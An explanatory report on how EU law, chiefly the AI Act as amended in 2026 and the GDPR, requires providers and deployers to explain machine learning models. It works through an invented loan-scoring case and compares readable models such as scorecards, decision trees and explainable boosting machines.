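# Explaining and reverse-engineering machine learning models under EU law

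## What explaining and reverse-engineering a model mean

A machine learning model is a mathematical function that a computer has fitted to examples. Banks use these models to score loan applications, employers use them to sort job candidates, and chatbots run on very large ones. Explaining a model means giving someone an accurate account of what it does or why it produced a particular result. Reverse-engineering a model means working out how it operates by studying the finished product, because no document describes its workings or because whoever holds that document will not share it.

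European Union law requires explanations in several situations, mainly through two regulations. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets obligations that increase with the risk of how an AI system is used. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 amended it in July 2026. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Regulation (EU) 2016/679, governs personal data, and some of its articles cover automated decisions about people. Both are harder to comply with because, for many models, developers cannot simply look up how the model reaches an answer.

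### Trained models and written software

In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules. If a lender wants its program to refuse anyone with three missed payments, a programmer writes that rule into the code, and an employee can later read it to find out why the program refused a customer.

The developer of a machine learning model chooses the training data, which for a lender might be records of old loans and whether the borrowers repaid them. The developer also chooses an architecture, the general form of the function, which fixes how many adjustable numbers it has and how they combine, and a training goal, which is usually to make some measure of error as small as possible. For a neural network, the type of model behind most current AI, a computer then goes through the data many times, repeatedly shifting the adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, a little in whichever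 direction lowers the error. The result is a long list of numbers. If the finished model gives lower scores to people who have missed payments, it does so because that reduced the error on the old loans, not because a developer wrote that rule.

The AI Act describes the same procedure. The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the Act's definitions, defines training data as data used for "fitting its learnable parameters", where "its" refers to the AI system. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), developers of deep neural networks need only design the training process, and in almost all cases they do not understand the resulting mechanisms. *AI is a technology like wheat and horses* (Ruby, 2026), written for a general audience, compares AI to crops and livestock. The engineer who designed a car could, given enough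 time, explain what every part is for, but the people who shaped wheat to their needs never designed its parts. The comparison is loose, since a developer can inspect and copy every number in a model, but it distinguishes selecting for a result from designing the means to it, and "develop" can mean either.

Some trained models are easy to follow. Schnurr (2025), in *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act*, gives logistic regression and decision trees as examples. Logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability. A decision tree is a branching series of simple questions. If either one is small, a person can read it directly, and it counts as a readable model. A model is opaque if people cannot follow its computation by reading it. The model may be too large or complicated, in which case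 even its developer cannot follow it, or the reader may not have access to it.

### An invented loan application

In an invented example, a lender uses an opaque model to score loan applications from 0 to 1 and refuses those that score below 0.50. The table compares one woman it refused with a reference applicant, who is also invented.

| | Applicant | Reference applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | 1,600 euros | 3,000 euros |
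| Missed payments | 2 | 0 |
| Time at current address | 6 months | 60 months |
| Score | 0.34 | 0.70 |

She writes to the lender and asks why.

### Four levels of explanation

The lender, or the company that built the model, might be able to tell her any of the following:

- how the developer built the model and what it optimised the model for, which means the data, the architecture and the training goal;
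- how the model behaves overall, for instance how often its predictions come true, whether scores tend to rise with income, and whether it makes more mistakes about some groups than about others;
- why the model gave one particular output, here 0.34, whether in terms of the facts that pulled her score down or of what would have had to differ for her to reach 0.50;
- by which internal steps the model computed that output, from the first quantities it derives from her data through to the score.

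Any competent developer should have records of how the model was built. Finding out how it behaves overall requires running it on many applications and counting the results. An applicant learns little about her own score from either, since a factor that lowers scores on average may have made little difference to hers. One way to investigate the reasons behind a single output is to feed the model altered versions of the application and compare the scores, which doesn't require examining the model's internals.

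In one sense, the developer already has the model's internal steps, because a computer can print every multiplication that led to 0.34. But printing them doesn't make them understandable. According to Schnurr, the values of billions of parameters completely specify a large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots, but knowing them does little to help anyone understand it. People need a description of the steps that is short enough, and in meaningful enough terms, to follow.

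Knowing how a model was built can reveal little about how it works. In one laboratory example, researchers studied a small transformer, the type of network used in large language models, that had learned modular addition. This is the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. Sharkey and colleagues recount that the network had learned a method based on the Fourier transform, a technique for breaking a quantity down into waves, rather than the simple carrying that people might use. Researchers understood this only in retrospect, even though they knew how the network was built.

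Good test results are no substitute either. The same review cites image models that recognise elephants more by skin texture than by shape, and models that identify fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. Testing for accuracy on more photographs of the same kind would not have revealed this. A credit model could likewise predict repayment well using a proxy that its developer would not want to defend.

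Conversely, someone who downloads a model with published weights can study its internal steps without learning what data it was trained on.

Nobody has a full account of the internal steps of the largest models. The interpretability team at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, publishes its work in the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, which opens with the remark that nobody really knows how modern large language models work internally. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the team has since shifted from seeking a complete account of the mechanisms to safety work with nearer-term benefits.

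### Two senses of reverse-engineering

Engineers have long taken apart other people's machines and programs to learn how they work. Sharkey and colleagues describe the same procedure for an engine, a piece of software or a neural network. The investigator breaks it into simpler parts, forms a hypothesis about what each part does and how the parts interact, and then tests the hypothesis, returning to the earlier steps if it fails. For machine learning models, however, "reverse-engineering" covers two activities that differ in what the investigator has access to.

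Reverse-engineering a network from the inside, which researchers call mechanistic interpretability, starts from its weights and its internal activity, the numbers it computes as it processes an input. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes the aim as identifying the features, circuits and learned algorithms behind a network's behaviour. These are roughly the things the network detects, the connections between them, and the procedures they form together. Elhage and colleagues, quoted in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), compared the work to turning a binary, the machine code a computer executes, back into source code that people can read. The comparison is imperfect because a network never had source code, so the investigator has no original to recover. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* acknowledges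 that the existence of any human-readable description is a guiding belief of the field.

Reverse-engineering a model from the outside requires only the ability to send inputs and see outputs. For example, someone could submit made-up applications to a lender's model, changing only the income, and see how the score changes. With enough outputs, they could make a fair guess at how the model treats each input. They could also use the outputs to train a second model that gives the same answers. This amounts to copying the first model, and it doesn't require understanding how that model works.

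People often call models "black boxes". Henry (2026), in *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain*, argues that the phrase combines two claims, that nobody can look inside and that nobody has finished understanding what is there. A language model is a black box to someone who reaches it through an API, the interface by which programs send text to a company's servers and get text back. Whoever holds the weights can read the model's internal state layer by layer, but that is still far from understanding it. Henry compares this to the worm *C. elegans*. Scientists have had the complete wiring diagram of its 302 neurons since the 1980s, and they still argue about what it does and why.

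Most interpretability methods need access to a model's weights and internal activity (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026, *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*), but the powerful models whose safety prompts much of this research are often proprietary. A business that builds a product on such a model can usually observe only the model's inputs and outputs.

### Transparency, interpretability and explanation

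Laws, standards and research papers often use the terms transparency, explainability and interpretability, but define them differently. Schnurr finds no clear consensus in the literature. He summarises the scheme of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in which transparency concerns what happened in a system, explainability how it reached a decision, and interpretability why it did so and what the result means to the user. Other writers arrange the terms in hierarchies that contradict each other. *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* (2026) puts explainability at the top, with transparency and interpretability beneath it. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) puts transparency at the top, with the other two as its components. Specialists also confuse the terms. A footnote added to *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* after publication corrects a definition of explainability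 that its source had written for interpretability.

The EU legislature gave transparency a broad meaning. Under Recital 27 of the AI Act, which the commentary *Transparency Obligations* quotes, transparency includes traceability and explainability. It also includes making people aware that they are dealing with an AI system, informing businesses that use a system of its capabilities and limitations, and informing the people it affects of their rights. The OECD's AI principle *Transparency and explainability* covers how a system is developed, trained and operated, but does not generally extend to disclosing source code or proprietary datasets.

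The disagreement over what "explanation" means is mostly between lawyers and engineers. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, observe that researchers tend to mean a technical account of an algorithm, while the law treats explanations as tools for accountability, human control and respect for human rights. Following ordinary language philosophy, they define an explanation as an answer to an explicit or implied question that helps its audience understand. The answer can cover more than causes, and it does not have to be tailored to each recipient, since the law sometimes addresses an "average" patient or customer.

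For simplicity, this report gives each term one meaning. Transparency means giving people information about a system, such as its purpose, data and known weaknesses. Interpretability is a property of the model, the degree to which a person can follow how its inputs lead to its outputs. An explanation is an answer someone gives to someone else about the model or one of its results.

In the loan case, one of these can easily exist without another. The lender could publish a long and honest document about its data and testing, and the applicant would still not know why she scored 0.34. The lender could also give her a short, clear reason even though nobody can read the model, by using a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training. That reason may not be true. Researchers use "faithfulness" to mean how well an explanation matches what the model actually computed. An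 explanation can be faithful even if the model discriminates, in which case, Sovrano and colleagues note, it shows the discrimination.

### Four audiences

RAI UK's *Transparency Toolkit version 1.1* (2025) describes transparency as "inherently relational", meaning that information has to make sense to a specific audience. Under EU law, the audiences are the provider, the deployer, the affected person and the authority.

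The provider is whoever develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under their own name. Providers themselves need explanations to find and repair faults. A finding about a model's internal steps may help their engineers even if it would mean nothing to a borrower.

A deployer, such as the lender, uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. The lender's staff have to judge how much to trust a score of 0.34, so they need to know what drove that result and where the model performs badly. If the lender developed the model itself, it is both provider and deployer, because Article 3 defines putting a system into service to include supplying it for one's own use.

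The applicant is an affected person, meaning someone about whom another party makes a decision with the help of an AI system. The Act relies on this term, but it is not among the 68 terms defined in the original version of Article 3. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) suggest in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* that a loan applicant might want to know whether earning more would be enough to get the loan. She may also think the lender made the wrong decision, and *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025) treats explanations as the source of the information people need to contest a decision.

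Authorities checking whether providers and deployers comply with the law usually need more than a summary written for customers. According to Schnurr, the AI Act lets authorities examine the technical documentation of high-risk systems (those put to sensitive uses such as credit scoring), while deployers receive selected parts of it in the instructions for use. The selection is easier to read and can protect the provider's trade secrets. Nannini, in *Habemus a Right to an Explanation*, reports that the legal scholar Margot Kaminski sees the GDPR as a similar layered system, in which individuals receive meaningful information about automated decisions, and regulators and expert third parties get deeper access.

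## Which EU rules require an explanation, and how deep it must go

Several EU laws create separate duties to explain machine learning models to different people, and more than one can apply to the same model. The dates below reflect the July 2026 amendments to the AI Act, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

| Rule | Who must explain | To whom | What they must explain | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
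| AI Act, Article 11 and Annex IV | Provider of a high-risk system | Authorities | General logic, design choices, what the system optimises for | 2 December 2027 (Annex III), 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Provider of a high-risk system | Deployer | Capabilities, limits and how to interpret the output | Same dates |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Provider of a high-risk system | The deployer's overseeing staff | Whatever they need to interpret the output correctly | Same dates |
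| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer of most Annex III systems | Affected person | The system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements | 2 August 2026, subject to Article 111(2) |
| AI Act, Article 53 | Provider of a general-purpose AI model | Businesses that build on the model; authorities on request | The model's design, capabilities and limits | 2 August 2025 |
| GDPR, Articles 13 to 15 and 22 | Controller | The person whose data it uses | Meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions | 25 May 2018 |
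| Consumer credit, Directive (EU) 2023/2225, Article 18 | Lender | Consumer | The creditworthiness assessment, including the logic and risks of automated processing | 20 November 2026 |
| Platform work, Directive (EU) 2024/2831, Articles 9 and 11 | Digital labour platform | Workers, their representatives and authorities | Main parameters of automated systems; reasons for individual decisions | 2 December 2026 (deadline for national laws) |
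| Digital Services Act, Regulation (EU) 2022/2065, Articles 17, 27 and 40 | Online platforms | Users; regulators too, for the largest platforms | Main parameters of recommendations; reasons for removing content | 17 February 2024 |
| Product liability, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, Article 9 | Defendant, often the manufacturer | Court and claimant | Relevant evidence about the product | Products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 |

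The AI Act, the GDPR and the Digital Services Act are regulations, which apply directly. The rules on consumer credit, platform work and product liability are directives, which each member state turns into its own law, so a developer has to check the national version as well. The GDPR's "controller" is whoever decides why and how to process personal data, which in the loan example is the lender.

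The refused applicant can rely on the GDPR, which entitles her to information about automated decisions, and on the consumer credit rules, which have applied since 20 November 2026, without waiting for the AI Act. The Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR, but Parliament and the Council were still negotiating them in July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

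The AI Act's most detailed duties concern high-risk systems. Point 5(b) of Annex III covers systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score, except those for detecting financial fraud, so the lender's model is high-risk. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a markup of the whole Act, shows that the July amendments changed little in the articles on explanation. Articles 13 and 14 are unchanged, and Article 11 now lets slightly larger companies use a simplified documentation form previously reserved for small and medium-sized ones.

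### Article 11 and Annex IV: technical documentation

The provider must write technical documentation before the system goes on the market and keep it up to date. It must show national authorities and notified bodies, the organisations that check certain products before sale, that the system complies. Annex IV lists the minimum contents, "as applicable to the relevant AI system".

Point 2(b) of the annex comes closest to asking how a model works. The provider has to describe:

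- the general logic of the system and its algorithms;
- the key design choices, with the reasons and assumptions behind them, including assumptions about the people the system will assess;
- the main classification choices;
- what the system "is designed to optimise for";
- "the relevance of the different parameters";
- the expected output and its quality;
- any trade-offs made to meet the Act's technical requirements.

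The provider of the loan model could write most of this from its own records, without looking inside the model. The model takes in facts about an applicant and returns a score. It was trained to minimize errors in predicting which past borrowers repaid, and a developer decided how late a payment had to be before the loan counted as a default.

"The relevance of the different parameters" is harder to interpret, because "parameters" has several meanings. Engineers usually mean a network's weights, and Article 3 uses "learnable parameters" in that sense. On that reading, the provider would have to say what each of perhaps billions of numbers contributes, which nobody can do for a large network. Article 3 also mentions non-learnable parameters, the settings a developer fixes before training, such as the number of layers. In the Digital Services Act, the "main parameters" are the criteria behind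 a platform's recommendations. In that sense, a credit model's parameters would include income and missed payments.

The context counts against the most demanding reading, because point 2(b) concerns design specifications and nobody designs individual weights. A cautious provider can document both its training settings and the overall influence of each input. Neither is especially difficult, and together they cover the two workable readings.

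Point 2(e) requires an assessment of the human oversight measures the system needs, including technical measures that help deployers interpret its outputs. A provider therefore has to consider what the lender's staff will need to understand a score, and record its conclusion. Adding an explanation tool and mentioning it in the documentation is not enough. Point 2(g) also requires the provider to include signed and dated test reports and the metrics it used for accuracy and potentially discriminatory impacts.

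No outsider has to read a credit model's documentation before launch. Recital 43 of the amending regulation, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), indicates that among Annex III systems only biometric ones currently involve a notified body. Providers of the other systems check their own documentation under a procedure called internal control. They must keep it available to authorities for ten years, so the first critical reader of the "general logic" may well be an official investigating a complaint.

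### Article 13: transparency towards deployers

Article 13(1) requires the provider to design the system so that its operation is "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to understand the output and use it properly. Article 13(3) lists what the instructions for use must contain.

Some of the list is unconditional. The instructions must state the system's intended purpose, its tested level of accuracy, and the known or foreseeable circumstances that could lead to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Other items carry a qualifier. The provider must give the system's performance on specific groups of people "when appropriate". The items that deal most directly with explanation apply only "where applicable":

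- under point (b)(iv), the system's technical capabilities and characteristics "to provide information that is relevant to explain its output";
- under point (b)(vii), information that enables deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately.

If the loan model returns three reasons with every score, the instructions must describe that feature. If it returns only a number, the words "where applicable" appear to let the provider leave out point (b)(iv). Point (d) has no such qualifier, but it too only requires the provider to describe the technical measures it has "put in place" to help deployers interpret outputs.

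Explanation is still mandatory, because qualifiers such as "where applicable" appear in the list in Article 13(3) but not in Article 13(1). A provider that sold the lender a bare number, with no indication of what it measured or when to distrust it, might have nothing to report under point (b)(iv) but would still breach Article 13(1).

Article 13(1) of the AI Act requires "an appropriate type and degree" of transparency for providers and deployers to comply with their duties in Section 3 of the same chapter, so how much is enough depends on those duties. A deployer's duties include following the instructions, assigning competent people to oversee the system, and monitoring how it runs. The right of affected persons to an explanation is in a different chapter, in Article 86, so Article 13(1) does not expressly oblige a provider to equip a lender to explain its decision to an applicant. A lender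 that buys a scoring system would be wise to include that obligation in the contract.

### Article 14: correctly interpreting the output

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Under Article 14(4)(c), the provider must deliver it so that the people overseeing it can "correctly interpret" its output, "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available". Article 14(4) also requires that they be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and decide to disregard or reverse an output.

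At a minimum, the lender's staff need to know whether 0.34 means that about 34 in 100 similar borrowers repay, or only that the borrower ranks below someone who scores 0.50. A ranking doesn't show how many people repay, so an employee who reads it as a probability has misinterpreted it.

Deciding whether to override the score takes more information. Suppose the applicant shows that her two missed payments were her bank's mistake. An employee can judge whether to disregard the 0.34 only if they know how much the missed payments affected it. The right to disregard an output, in Article 14(4)(d), is of little use to someone who doesn't know what the output is based on. This is the best argument in the operative text for explanations of individual results, at least where staff make case-by-case decisions.

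The duty still has limits. The provider must enable these things "as appropriate and proportionate", and must build oversight measures into the system only "when technically feasible". The word "available" also ties the standard to existing tools, which improve over time. The word "correctly" makes the duty stricter. If an explanation tool attributes a score to income when missed payments drove it, the tool has not enabled staff to interpret the output correctly, even if its charts are clear.

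### When the duties start, and which systems escape them

The original AI Act would have applied these articles to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 and to AI in products regulated under Annex I, such as medical devices, a year later. The Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the earlier deadline, and moved the dates to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. Recital 40 attributes the delay to late standards and guidance and to member states that had not set up their authorities in time. In White & Case's assessment, companies have gained time but not much relief from the work itself.

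Many existing systems will stay outside the rules for longer, some perhaps permanently. If a high-risk system was on the market or in service before the new dates, the amended Article 111(2) applies the Act to its operators only when the system's design changes significantly afterwards. Under Recital 39, this test applies to the type and model of a system, not to each copy. A provider that lawfully sold one unit before the deadline can therefore keep selling identical units under the old rules.

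Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes. If the hypothetical lender started using its model in 2026 and does not change the design, Articles 11, 13 and 14 never apply to that model, but a benefits agency with an equally old model for assessing claims has until August 2030 to comply.

Article 86 formally began to apply on 2 August 2026, because the Omnibus postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. But Article 111(2), read literally, suspends Article 86 for older systems, because it exempts their operators from "this Regulation", not just from Chapter III, and the Act's definition of operators includes deployers. The GDPR and the consumer credit rules contain no such exemption.

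It is unclear what counts as a significant change of design. This matters a great deal for machine learning because lenders retrain their models as new repayment data comes in. Recital 177 of the original Act treats the term as equivalent to "substantial modification", which Article 3(23) defines as a change that the provider did not plan in the initial conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. An older system never went through a conformity assessment, so there is no plan to compare the change with. Retraining the same architecture on newer loans looks like maintenance, and replacing a decision tree with a neural network looks like a new design, but providers have to guess about changes in between. The rule also gives providers a reason to launch before December 2027 and then avoid redesigns, even those that would make a system easier to explain.

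### Standards and guidelines

Phrases such as "sufficiently transparent" are too vague to guide developers. The EU usually addresses this with harmonised standards, which are detailed technical documents that companies may choose to follow. The Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* explains that a system developed in accordance with such a standard has a legal presumption of conformity if the Commission has published the standard's reference in the Official Journal. An authority that wants to find fault must then rebut that presumption.

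The standards are very late. The Commission asked the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC for them in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a page last updated in October 2026, they missed that deadline and then an extended one in August 2025. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) took what they called an exceptional measure. If a draft passes its public enquiry, they publish it without a formal vote and leave the comments for the next version.

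The first result came a year later, on 19 October 2026, when the Commission announced that it had published the reference of EN 18286:2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). The standard covers quality management, meaning a provider's internal procedures. It was still the only harmonised standard for high-risk systems when European Parliament Research updated its page two days later.

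The standard that matters most for explanation has been hard to locate. An early plan listed by Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's official quality portal, put logging, transparency and human oversight together in a draft called prEN 18229-1. In March 2026, ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), an entry in the Serbian standards catalogue, listed a Part 3 on "Transparency and human oversight". By May, prEN 18229-1, CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covered only logging. When the German standards body published the draft of Part 3 in August, as DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), its title was "Human oversight". The enquiry on that draft ran until 7 October. Neither draft's title now mentions transparency, and the titles don't show where its requirements went.

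Outsiders also have trouble following the drafting of the EU's AI standards. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, asked the Commission to be more open about it (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

Official guidelines are not much further along. Article 96 requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, which include the three articles on explanation. According to *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* (Duball, 2026), the Commission missed a February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems are high-risk and released drafts on 19 May. Those drafts cover only classification, and the *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (European Commission, 2026) leave the requirements themselves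 to guidelines "in the future". The Omnibus set a deadline of 1 August 2027 for guidance on how the Act fits with product safety laws, but none for guidance on what Article 13 requires.

A provider must meet the requirements even where harmonised standards are missing. If it has applied none, it must describe in detail the solutions it adopted instead, under point 7 of Annex IV. For now, a provider has to choose its own way of making outputs interpretable and write down why that is good enough.

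### Does any clause require reverse-engineering?

Annex IV of the AI Act covers how the developer built the system, Article 13(3) mostly covers how it behaves overall, and Articles 13(1) and 14(4)(c) cover interpreting its outputs. No clause mentions reverse-engineering or explicitly requires an account of the internal steps by which a model computes an output. The dispute is over whether all of these duties can be met without understanding those steps.

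On the demanding reading, a provider must either use a readable model or work out how its opaque one operates. The text gives this reading some support. Article 13(1) concerns the transparency of the system's "operation", and recital 72 states that deployers should be able to "understand how the AI system works". The Act's purpose also supports it. The European Commission's *AI Act* page justifies the law partly on the ground that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision, which makes it hard to tell whether someone suffered an unfair disadvantage. That problem remains if providers may go on selling systems that nobody understands. The practical argument is that a credit model could pass its accuracy tests while relying on a cue as unsound as the fishermen's fingers that image models used to recognise fish.

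The modest reading is that the provider must give the deployer enough information to use the output properly, by whatever method. Panigutti and colleagues (2023), several of whom worked at the Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, set out this reading in *The Role of Explainable AI in the Context of the AI Act*. In their view, the Act relies on documentation and human oversight, and neither bans opaque systems nor requires explainable AI techniques, which they considered too immature to mandate. They disagreed with some commentators who expected the Act to force companies to replace black-box models with transparent ones. They were analysing the draft Act, but the final Article 13(1) keeps the draft's central test of whether the deployer can interpret the output.

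The modest reading fits the words better. Articles 13(1) and 14(4)(c) refer to interpreting a system's output. A doctor can correctly interpret a blood test without knowing the chemistry inside the analyser, provided she knows what it measures, how often it errs and what can distort its results. The phrase "where applicable" would also be odd in a law that required the internal workings of every high-risk system to be explainable. Recital 72 is the strongest text against this reading, but the Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* (1998) that recitals have no binding legal force.

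In June 2023 Parliament adopted a much stronger version of Article 13 than the final one. It would have required that providers and users be able to "reasonably understand the system's functioning", and that providers use "all technical means available", in line with the state of the art, to make the output interpretable. Users were to know in general how the system worked, well enough to explain its decisions to the affected person. Under that wording, a provider that ignored a workable method of reverse-engineering would have struggled to comply. The final text dropped these requirements and returned to the Commission's wording on interpreting the output. Parliament had also wanted the instructions to state the degree to which a system could explain its decisions. A weaker version of that requirement survives in Article 13(3)(b)(iv), qualified by "where applicable".

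Parliament's draft Article 28b went further. It would have required developers of foundation models, roughly what the Act now calls general-purpose AI models, to achieve appropriate levels of "interpretability", along with performance, predictability and safety. The final chapter on general-purpose models contains no such duty. The omission is weaker evidence than the history of Article 13, because the negotiators replaced Article 28b as a whole and may never have considered "interpretability" separately.

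The Omnibus provides more recent evidence that the Act does not require a full account of a model's internal steps. It added Annex XIV, which lists the types of AI that notified bodies can apply to assess, including generative systems, systems built on general-purpose models, and "Agentic AI". So in July 2026 the legislature was preparing for high-risk systems of these kinds to pass a conformity assessment. No system built on the largest models could pass if the Act required a full account of their internal steps, because nobody has one.

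Other EU laws do not obviously require deeper explanations. *Legal Requirements on Explainability in Machine Learning* (Bibal et al., 2021) sorts European duties by how much they require someone to reveal. The lightest duties require the main features behind a decision, and heavier ones require all the features or how they combined in a particular case. The heaviest require the logic of the model as a whole, but even that is a description of how inputs lead to outputs. A company can provide this description by showing the model if it is readable, but can only approximate it if the model is opaque.

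That approximation creates a problem for the modest reading. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Frész et al., 2024) compares several fields of law and finds that each needs different things from an explanation, and that current methods do not fully meet those needs, above all on correctness. A provider may be free to choose its method, but Article 14(4)(c) still uses the word "correctly". If the loan model's provider tests its explanation tool and finds that it often names the wrong factor, it cannot keep relying on that tool. It could switch to a readable model, find a better tool, narrow the use for which it sells the system, or try to reverse-engineer the network. The Act leaves that choice to the provider.

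## Choosing a model that can be explained

A lender that has not yet built its scoring system can avoid much of this difficulty by choosing a readable model, because it then does not need to produce post-hoc explanations or test whether they are faithful. For tabular data, with a row for each applicant and a column for each fact about her, the main readable options are scorecards, small decision trees and additive models.

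### Scorecards

A scorecard adds or deducts whole points for facts about a person and compares the total with a pass mark. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, traces such systems back to at least 1928, when the Burgess model predicted which offenders would break the terms of their parole. It gave people points for being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant". A model can be readable and still unfair, as this one was, but readers can see which factors make it unfair.

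If the lender in the running example used a scorecard, the applicant's might look like this:

| | Her application | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Starting points | | 70 |
| Monthly income | 1,600 euros | −10 |
| Missed payments | 2 | −15 |
| Time at current address | 6 months | −5 |
| Total | | 40 |

The pass mark is 50, so the lender refuses her. She can check every line. If she had missed no payments, she would have scored 55. An income of 3,000 euros, like the reference applicant's, would have given her exactly 50, enough to pass. A longer stay at her address would have raised her score only to 45.

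The opaque model makes the same three deductions, on a scale from 0 to 1, and subtracts another 0.06 because she has both missed payments and moved recently: 0.70 − 0.10 − 0.15 − 0.05 − 0.06 = 0.34. It learned this from the old loans, where such borrowers defaulted more often than the separate deductions would predict. If the pattern holds for new borrowers, the opaque model is more accurate and the scorecard is too lenient with people like her.

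Both models refuse her, but they support different advice. If her income were 3,000 euros, the scorecard would accept her, but the opaque model would give her 0.44 and still refuse her. So if the lender uses the opaque model to decide, it can't send her the scorecard as its reason.

People used to choose the facts and the points by hand. An algorithm can now do it, and Rudin describes the usual goal as making this sum as small as possible:

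share of training cases the model gets wrong + λ × size of the model

Size might be the number of lines in the scorecard, and λ is the penalty for each line. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a line only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. Finding the best scorecard can take a lot of computation. Rounding the weights of a logistic regression is quicker, but Rudin reports that it tends not to give accurate models.

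### Small decision trees

A decision tree for the same loans might first check whether the applicant has missed any payments. If she has, it checks whether she moved within the last year, and if she did, it rejects the application. A reader can follow the path to the decision. The path can also depend on a combination of facts, so the tree can include the effect that the scorecard left out.

The path through the tree would tell the applicant less about how close she came to getting the loan. This path doesn't use her income, and she would need to see the rest of the tree to know whether her income would have mattered on another path. A tree can also refuse a loan to someone who moved 11 months ago and grant one to an otherwise identical applicant who moved 13 months ago, because they fall on different sides of a threshold.

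Trees are readable only when they are small, and each extra level can double the number of end points, so six levels allow up to 64. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of readable models, capped its trees at six levels because deeper ones typically have hundreds or thousands of nodes. Standard training methods make trees larger than necessary because they add one question at a time without revising earlier ones. According to Rudin, they might use 200 conditions where five would give the same accuracy. Newer methods search for the best small tree by considering all its questions together, but methods of this sort took significantly longer to train in the benchmark.

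### Additive models

An additive model replaces the fixed deductions of a scorecard with a curve for each input:

score = starting value + f₁(income) + f₂(missed payments) + f₃(time at address)

The computer fits the curves to the data, and they can take almost any shape. A second missed payment might lower the sum more than the first did, and extra income might stop raising the sum once income passes 4,000 euros. When the model predicts a yes-or-no outcome such as repayment, it usually converts the sum into a probability. A reader can look at each curve separately and would be able to spot an odd dip at one income level and investigate it.

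The best-known current version is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), available in the open-source package InterpretML. It builds its curves from many tiny decision trees. Training cycles through the inputs, and each new tree uses a single input to correct a little of the remaining error. Because no tree in this stage mixes inputs, the software can add up all the trees for an input such as income, store the result as one lookup table, and draw it as a graph.

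An EBM can then add terms for selected pairs of inputs, each shown as a coloured grid. In the loan example, a term for missed payments and time at address could account for the extra deduction of 0.06. The lender would get the same 0.34 as the opaque model and could still show the applicant where each part came from.

A drawback of explainable boosting machines (EBMs) is their size. In the experiments in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026), EBMs had 3,273 components on average, while the more compact readable models had between 94 and 140. An applicant needs only the few values that apply to her, but an auditor who wants to check the whole model has to go through thousands. It is questionable whether a model that large is still readable as a whole.

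### Rudin's argument

In a 2019 journal paper, Duke University computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that organisations making high-stakes decisions should use readable models instead of explaining opaque ones.

One of Rudin's arguments is that any explanation simpler than the opaque model it describes must sometimes be wrong. If it matched the model in every case, the lender could use the explanation instead. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and nobody knows which. An explanation can also match the model's outputs while relying on different inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. ProPublica journalists approximated it with a linear model that included race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin thinks COMPAS may not depend on race, except through race's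 correlation with age and criminal history.

This objection is strongest against explanations that work as simplified copies of the model. The lender can check a statement such as "With no missed payments you would have scored 0.55" on the model itself by running the altered application. Some feature attributions are exact too. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) explains that software can calculate SHAP values, a common form of attribution, without estimating them for models built from many decision trees. Rudin answers that statements like the one about missed payments do little to help people combine a score with facts the model never received.

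Readable models do have an advantage there. If the applicant proves that the missed payments were her bank's mistake, an employee with the scorecard can add back 15 points by hand. If she brings evidence about something the scorecard doesn't cover, the employee can see that it didn't affect the total.

Simple models that use few factors also reduce data-entry errors. COMPAS needs more than 130 factors, and Rudin calculates that if staff mistype 1% of entries, more than half of all forms will contain an error.

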